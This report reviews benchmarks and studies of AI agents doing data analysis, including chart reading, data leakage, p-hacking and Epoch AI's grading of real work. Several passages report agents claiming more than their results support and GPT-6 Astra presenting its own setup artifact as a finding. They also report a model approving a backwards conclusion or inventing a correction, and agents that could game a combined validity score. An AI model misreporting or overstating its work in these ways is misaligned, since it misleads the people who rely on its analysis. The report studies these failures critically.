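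The models mainly had trouble with charts that contradicted their prior assumptions, rather than with reading charts in general. When Posit showed them finished charts without having them write the code, Claude Opus 4.5 read 100% correctly, GPT-5.2 97% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87%.

Posit tried several fixes on Claude Opus 4.5, including private notes, longer reasoning and a second model that described the chart first. None raised its score in the hardest condition above about 10%. When Posit made a model begin its answer with the correct description, the rest of the answer contradicted it.

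Newer models solved most of the problem without any of these remedies. Posit (2026) reports that the record in the hardest condition was 12% in September 2025, 33% in December and 39% in March 2026. It then rose to 67% with Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and 73% with Claude Fable 5 in June. Almost all of Fable's failures came on charts where a biology safety filter had passed the request to an older model. Posit thinks a human data scientist would score close to 100%.

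Posit then tried to build a harder version by using the same trick in longer, more realistic conversations, but the trick no longer worked. Posit also had models alter a dataset, then secretly showed them a chart of the original data. The models noticed that their change was missing.

The successor, bluffbench2, therefore uses small flaws like those in real records. The agent first spends a few turns on unrelated tables and charts, while automatic reminders clutter the conversation. The user then asks for an ordinary chart, such as body mass index against cholesterol. In that chart, about 30 points lie exactly on a straight line because one study site filled in missing cholesterol values with a formula. Other charts show the effects of stuck sensors, swapped columns or mixed units. A model gets full credit if it mentions the flaw unprompted and half credit if it does so only when the user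 asks what it sees.

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best scores in July 2026, at 16%. Altman and Couch (2026) add in *AI Newsletter* that no OpenAI model scored above 10%. Fable found about a quarter of the flaws when it plotted only the data and none when it added a fitted line.

Whether models notice a flaw depends heavily on its size. In an earlier version of the cholesterol chart, about 50 points lay on the line, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently noticed them. Posit concludes that models usually fail to see the smaller flaws, rather than seeing them and not reporting them. But Posit made the flaws subtler until models missed them, so the 16% partly reflects how hard Posit chose to make the test. Posit writes that an attentive analyst would excel at bluffbench2 but reports no human scores.

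Posit also has an interest in the result. Its assistant works in short steps so that a person can follow the analysis, and a test on which models miss things supports that design.

Posit does not appear to have published newer scores, and the July results predate all four models that pass Plotly's whole exam. Those models' success in finding the hidden needles does not mean they would do well on bluffbench2, because a model can find a needle by running calculations on the table without seeing the pattern on a chart.

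### Better models or better context?

dbt Labs supported a benchmark whose creator came to doubt that comparing models was the most useful thing to do. Benn Stancil, a founder of the analytics company Mode, built ADE-bench with help from dbt Labs and from Macro, whose software supplies context to data agents. An agent receives a copy of a database and the code that prepares its tables. It might have to fix a bug or build a missing table, and the benchmark checks the result against an answer key. Some analytical questions are multiple choice. One asks which of six criticisms apply to an analysis of whether racing drivers have become faster.

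Stancil originally wanted a leaderboard of models. He later concluded that the biggest gains would come from more context, meaning definitions, documentation and other knowledge about the business, and were unlikely to come from better models. He cites the finance company Ramp, whose data agent struggled until staff in each part of the business wrote down what they knew. His article reports no model scores, with or without added context. dbt Labs and Macro both sell products that help companies supply such context.

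Plotly's results contradict the first half of his conclusion. Plotly kept the questions and the harness the same, and OpenAI's models still went from 20 passes to 43. Posit's first chart test is perhaps even stronger evidence, because Posit tried several ways to help an older model and none worked, but newer models then improved without that help.

But Plotly's exam cannot show how much context would help, because Plotly never varied the context it gave the models. An exam question also has to supply most of what the model needs, or nobody could fairly mark the answer wrong. Many questions at work leave out information the model needs. If a company counts canceled orders as booked revenue and nobody has recorded this, even a very intelligent model has no way to know.

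Other results suggest that models score much higher when they have context about the data. In Hex's *We had to build new evals for Fable*, from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.5% on questions about data with a semantic model, which is a layer of agreed definitions for a company's measures, and 65% on questions about data without one. The difference is only a rough guide, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty and Hex's product includes semantic models.

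The Data Agent Benchmark is a closer comparison. Each of its tasks spreads the data over at least two database systems, with customer or product codes that don't match and unclear table definitions (Husain, *Evals for Data Agents*, 2026). In *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026), a conventional agent scored 84.1%, while a version that first learned how the company's records correspond scored 94.7%. Failed attempts fell from 34 to 12 out of 270. The same team designed both agents, so it had a reason to want the second one to score higher.

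However, context alone is not enough. Every agent on DABstep can read the manual with the fee rules, but most credible entries still fail about three-quarters of the hard tasks.

A model can also mistake correlation for causation, an error that a glossary of company terms would not prevent. In one DataBench task, models must determine whether orders that ship in several boxes cause more support tickets. Claude Opus 5 correctly found that tickets rise with the number of boxes, but it also said that each extra box causes complaints. The warehouse splits orders when stock is short or scattered, and those stock problems can themselves cause delays and complaints. The model needed to check why some orders had more boxes.

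Stancil is probably right about a company whose agent keeps using the wrong definition of revenue. But the evidence favors a better model for statistics traps and hidden needles, where OpenAI's recent models made most of their gains.

### Where the benchmarks agree and clash

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | What it demands beyond Plotly's exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataBench | 100 | At least 85% (Aug 2026) | Sorting out a whole company's conflicting records |
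| ClickHouse's benchmark | 201 | 76.6% (Sep 2026) | Finding the right tables among 865 columns |
| AA-AnalystAgent | 80 | 62.5% (Dec 2026) | The right answer on all five attempts |
| DABstep, hard tasks | 378 | 26% for credible named entries, but Hex cites 89% on DABstep | Applying rules from a long manual |
| Data Agent Benchmark | 270 attempts | 94.7% (Sep 2026) | Matching records across different databases |
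| bluffbench, hardest condition | Charts of altered data | 73% (Jun 2026) | Believing a chart that contradicts famous data |
| bluffbench2 | Charts with small flaws | 16% (Jul 2026) | Noticing a flaw that nobody asked about |
| ADE-bench | Database repairs and analysis | No model scores in Stancil's article | Working with the code that prepares the data |

The benchmarks largely agree that models still fail mainly because they choose a wrong approach. Brown found that models rarely write database queries that fail to run, and that a wrong plan caused 53% to 82% of the failures of each model that had a substantial number. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts and found that in 57% the model had settled on a wrong idea early and kept to it until the end. This fits Plotly's exam, where the better models differ from the rest in their judgment.

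The other benchmarks also show that price is a poor guide to quality. On AA-AnalystAgent in August, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese model MiMo-V2.5-Pro both scored 20%, but Claude cost $1.34 per task and MiMo cost $0.05. Hex found that GPT-5.6 Luna performed nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol for about a fourteenth of the cost.

The dates of the improvement match less well. Scores on bluffbench jumped in May and June 2026, just before the first A on Plotly's exam. But in June, Hex described Claude Fable 5 as the first model since Claude Opus 4.5 to improve meaningfully at analytical reasoning, which implies an earlier advance in fall 2025. Plotly's results dipped that season, perhaps partly because they leave out Opus 4.5.

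The findings conflict more sharply on impossible requests. These were the easiest kind for GPT-4o on Plotly's exam, where it passed four of five, but Hex says models perform worst when the data cannot settle the question. Hex's examples are less obvious than a missing column. In one, a user asks whether to approve a batch of customer merges left over from an acquisition. Claude Fable 5, at maximum effort, wrote that nothing linked the records but still recommended merging a hundred of them. Examiners also find it hard to decide what is impossible. Hex had to change five tasks it had designed to be impossible because Fable 5 kept finding correct ways to do them.

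Plotly's perfect scores are higher than the results on other benchmarks partly because Plotly tested newer models. Hex, ClickHouse and Posit published their results before GPT-6 Astra came out, and the newest models might score much higher on all three tests. AA-AnalystAgent is the best check on this because its leaderboard includes GPT-6.2 Astra. That model was right on fewer than 72% of its attempts on average, so newer models do not explain the whole difference.

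## What people find when they check methods and grade real work

On a benchmark with set answers, a model passes by reaching the right answer, even if its method would fail on other data. A check of AI agents' methods on 220 data science tasks found at least one methodological failure in most of their solutions, according to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026). This was true of stronger models and more complex harnesses too.

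SnipVote publishes pairs of AI-written summaries of new research and asks readers to vote for the better one. Its two summaries of this October 2026 paper agree on the main finding, but neither names the models, explains who judged the solutions or gives a failure rate more precise than "most", which could mean 55% or 95%.

"At least one failure" can also sound worse than it is. If an audit applies ten separate checks and every solution has a 93% chance of passing each, just over half of the solutions will fail at least one. Some failures hardly affect the result, but SnipVote gives two examples that can ruin it: improper validation and data leakage.

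### How data leakage raises a score

An agent may build a predictive model, a much smaller program that learns from past records to predict new cases. Leakage occurs when that model relies on information that nobody will have when the prediction is due.

Suppose a phone company wants to know which customers are about to leave so it can offer them a discount. It gives an agent last year's records of 20,000 customers, 2,000 of whom left. One column holds the date of the final bill, which staff fill in only after a customer leaves, so it has a date for all 2,000 and is blank for everyone else.

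The agent follows normal practice by training the predictive model on half of the records and testing it on the other half. If the agent includes the final-bill column, the model predicts every test customer correctly. The test cannot reveal the mistake because its records come from the same table, where staff have already filled in the column. The column is always blank for current customers, so the model predicts that none of them will leave.

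| Predictive model | Accuracy in the test | Leavers found in the test | Leavers found in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the final-bill date | 93% | 600 of 1,000 | About 600 of 1,000 |
| With the final-bill date | 100% | 1,000 of 1,000 | None |

Ranking these two models by accuracy would put the useless one first. An agent that tries many columns and keeps whatever raises accuracy will also choose it. The company might not notice for months, because a model that predicts nobody will leave is still right about the 90% who stay. One of SnipVote's summaries reports that leakage also went along with higher accuracy across the 220 tasks.

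Leakage can also happen when the training and test records overlap. If the phone company's table lists some customers twice, the predictive model may be tested on records it was trained on. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) checks AI systems that carry out research for four pitfalls, including this one.

*LeakBench* (2026) examines leakage by agents that build predictive models for hospitals. A patient's length of stay is a typical leaking column, because a hospital doesn't know it until the patient goes home. In one case, an undocumented "risk score" used length of stay or the patient's procedures, so a reviewer who read only the column names would have missed them.

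*LeakBench* therefore labels when each piece of information becomes available and uses programs to check what the agent used. A solution must pass all six checks. The paper does not combine them into one validity score because agents could learn to raise that score instead. Its main weakness is that it has not yet validated the checks themselves.

The questions Plotly has described ask for explanations and audits, so this kind of leakage probably matters little on its exam. But if Plotly grades only the final answer, the exam would also miss flawed methods. A model could try hundreds of combinations of columns, report the one that stands out and happen to name the planted pattern. The same method would often produce a false discovery in data with no planted pattern.

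### Searching until something turns up

An agent that makes enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance. Statisticians use the term p-hacking for reporting only those comparisons. Agents make p-hacking easier because they can run analyses in minutes that used to take weeks.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that agents show some caution about p-hacking even without a method to enforce it. The paper warns that their self-corrections give no statistical guarantee, and it proposes a method called selective replay to detect selective reporting and correct the statistics. A cautious agent may mention that it ran other tests, but readers can't judge the test it reported without knowing how many it ran and how it chose among them.

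*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes two simpler checks that alter the data in reasonable ways to see whether an agent can tell signal from noise. The phone company could do something similar by shuffling the column that records who left, so that no other column predicts it any more. If the agent still reported a strong predictor, the company would have good reason to doubt the original finding.

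Shuffling would not catch the final-bill mistake, because it breaks the link between the final-bill date and leaving. The agent would correctly find nothing in the shuffled table and then make the same mistake in the real one. To catch it, somebody has to know when staff fill in the column.

Repeating an analysis has a similar limit, because agents often make mistakes on the same questions each time. *CausalDS* (2026) tests how agents reason about cause and effect, and ran its questions three times. Agents failed on 28.9% of the graded answers, and about half of those failures were data science mistakes. When an agent made such a mistake on a question in at least one run, it made one in all three runs 51.9% of the time. That figure would have been about 1% if the mistakes had been spread randomly across all the questions.

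Cui and Alexander's advice to run an analysis several times therefore helps catch intermittent mistakes such as tool failures, which recurred in all three runs only 8.3% of the time. It will miss many mistakes in the analysis itself. The agents' numerical estimates also stayed almost the same from run to run, while the scores for the margins of error around them varied ten to a hundred times as much. A user who gets the same estimate three times may be more confident than the evidence justifies.

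Analysts can use sound methods and still reach different conclusions on the same question. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites research in which changing the model, or the analyst persona it was told to adopt, changed the conclusions that agents tended to reach, even among analyses that passed an audit of their methods. For such questions, an examiner has to judge whether the conclusion is reasonable and whether the analyst has explained the choices behind it.

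### Epoch AI grades models as it would its staff

The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand. Hong reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which passed all 43 of Plotly's questions, averaged 82% against that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

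In an earlier round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, another model with a perfect score on Plotly's exam, tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1. Both models' work met 65% of the requirements on Epoch's grading lists, as Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

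This rule is much harsher than an average suggests. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. A manager might still welcome a draft that needs two corrections, if someone can find the faults quickly.

In October the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. In November two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not as well as Epoch expects an employee to.

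GPT-6 Astra made the clearest analytical error in October, when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose two models would each solve 70% of the problems if they had enough tokens. One writes briefly and always finishes, while the other reasons at length and runs out of tokens on 40% of the problems. If the analyst counts every unfinished run as a failure, and the unfinished problems are no harder than the rest, the second model's score falls to 42%. The experiment then appears to show a large difference in ability, but the difference comes from the token budget the analyst chose.

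In Epoch's experiment, GPT-6 Astra reported an artifact as a real signal, the opposite of Particle-1's error on Plotly's wind farm question. GPT-6 Astra had passed every data quality question on Plotly's exam, but those questions used records made by somebody else. In Epoch's experiment it produced the data itself, so it had to consider whether its own setup had caused the signal.

In the research tasks of the November round, models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A model that relies on its first attempt would fall for a trap like the one with the support tickets. The second problem is harder to detect with an exam. An analyst could report 20 correct figures about falling sales and put the one that explains the fall in the last paragraph. Every figure would match an answer key, but a busy manager might never reach the explanation.

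Epoch's results also have limits, since they come from only eleven tasks that reflect one organization's preferences, including its chart style. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. The finding that "none met the standard on any task" therefore depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept.

### Asking a model to check its own work

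In Epoch's November results, models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to doubt that asking a model to review its work would fix the reliance on first attempts.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analyzed 800 attempts at research tasks, 100 by each of eight models. The paper calls the most common failure, found in 82.5% of attempts, "Uncorrected-SelfAware", which apparently means that the agent recognized a problem but did not fix it. In 78.1% of attempts the agent claimed more than its results supported, and in 77.5% its conclusions did not match its methods.

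Experts wrote the list of failures, but an AI judge applied it, so the exact rates depend on how strict that judge was. The consistency across models is harder to dismiss. For example, each of the eight models failed to vet data in 16 to 29 of its 100 attempts. This fits SnipVote's report that a stronger model does not remove the problem, though none of the four models with perfect scores on Plotly's exam were among the eight.

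An informal trial for the data science site KDnuggets shows how asking a model to check answers can go wrong. Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna three small tables and asked routine business questions. He then gave the answers back and asked the models to check everything before a presentation to executives. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a conclusion that was backwards. In another, the model invented a correction that made a right answer wrong.

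In one of Rosidi's examples, the reply gave an average delivery time of 2.6 days, measured from the day a parcel left the warehouse. Rosidi wanted the time from the customer's order, which averaged 6.09 days. The question is ambiguous, because a warehouse manager might have meant the time from dispatch, but Rosidi treats 2.6 as a plain mistake. A better criticism is that the reply led with one number when measuring from the order date more than doubles it.

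Rosidi's trial can illustrate a problem, but three small tables and two models are too few to show how common it is. Neither model got a perfect score on Plotly's exam.

### Which explanations hold up

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 passed every question on Plotly's exam but met Epoch's standard on none of its tasks. Their harnesses and settings may have differed, but both tests used models with the same names, so the models' age cannot be the main reason the grades conflict.

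Stricter grading explains part of the difference. Epoch expects work it could use without changes, while an answer on Plotly's exam only has to pass under rules that Plotly has not published. Even so, Claude Fable 5.1 met Epoch's standard on most of its attempts at the chart task.

Epoch's October results suggest that open-ended tasks are harder for models, since the same models did better on defined tasks in the same round. But open-ended tasks may also take longer and have more requirements, and the results do not show which of these differences matters most.

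The Remote Labor Index has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes it as a set of 240 real freelance projects, with human evaluators comparing each result with a paid professional's work. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects are worth $600 each on average, much larger than an exam question. They also include architecture and animation, so the overall rate is a poor guide to data analysis.

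Plotly could test one explanation by having experienced analysts read the work behind the four models' 172 correct answers. If the methods were sound, the models' trouble at Epoch would have more to do with long and open-ended work. If many of the methods were faulty, the exam's grading would partly explain why the models earned perfect scores but had trouble at Epoch.

A good defense of the exam is that much of what people ask analysts for is short and has a definite answer, so a model that handles such requests well is useful even if it cannot write a research report. ClickHouse filled its benchmark with questions its own employees had asked, and Epoch now partly automates the chart-making task it removed. None of these studies measures what share of an analyst's time goes to such requests, so they can't show how much of the job a perfect exam score covers.

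The reply is weaker when the person asking can't tell whether a question has a definite answer. Rosidi's simple-looking request for an average delivery time had two reasonable answers, and both left out the 18 of 40 orders that had never shipped.
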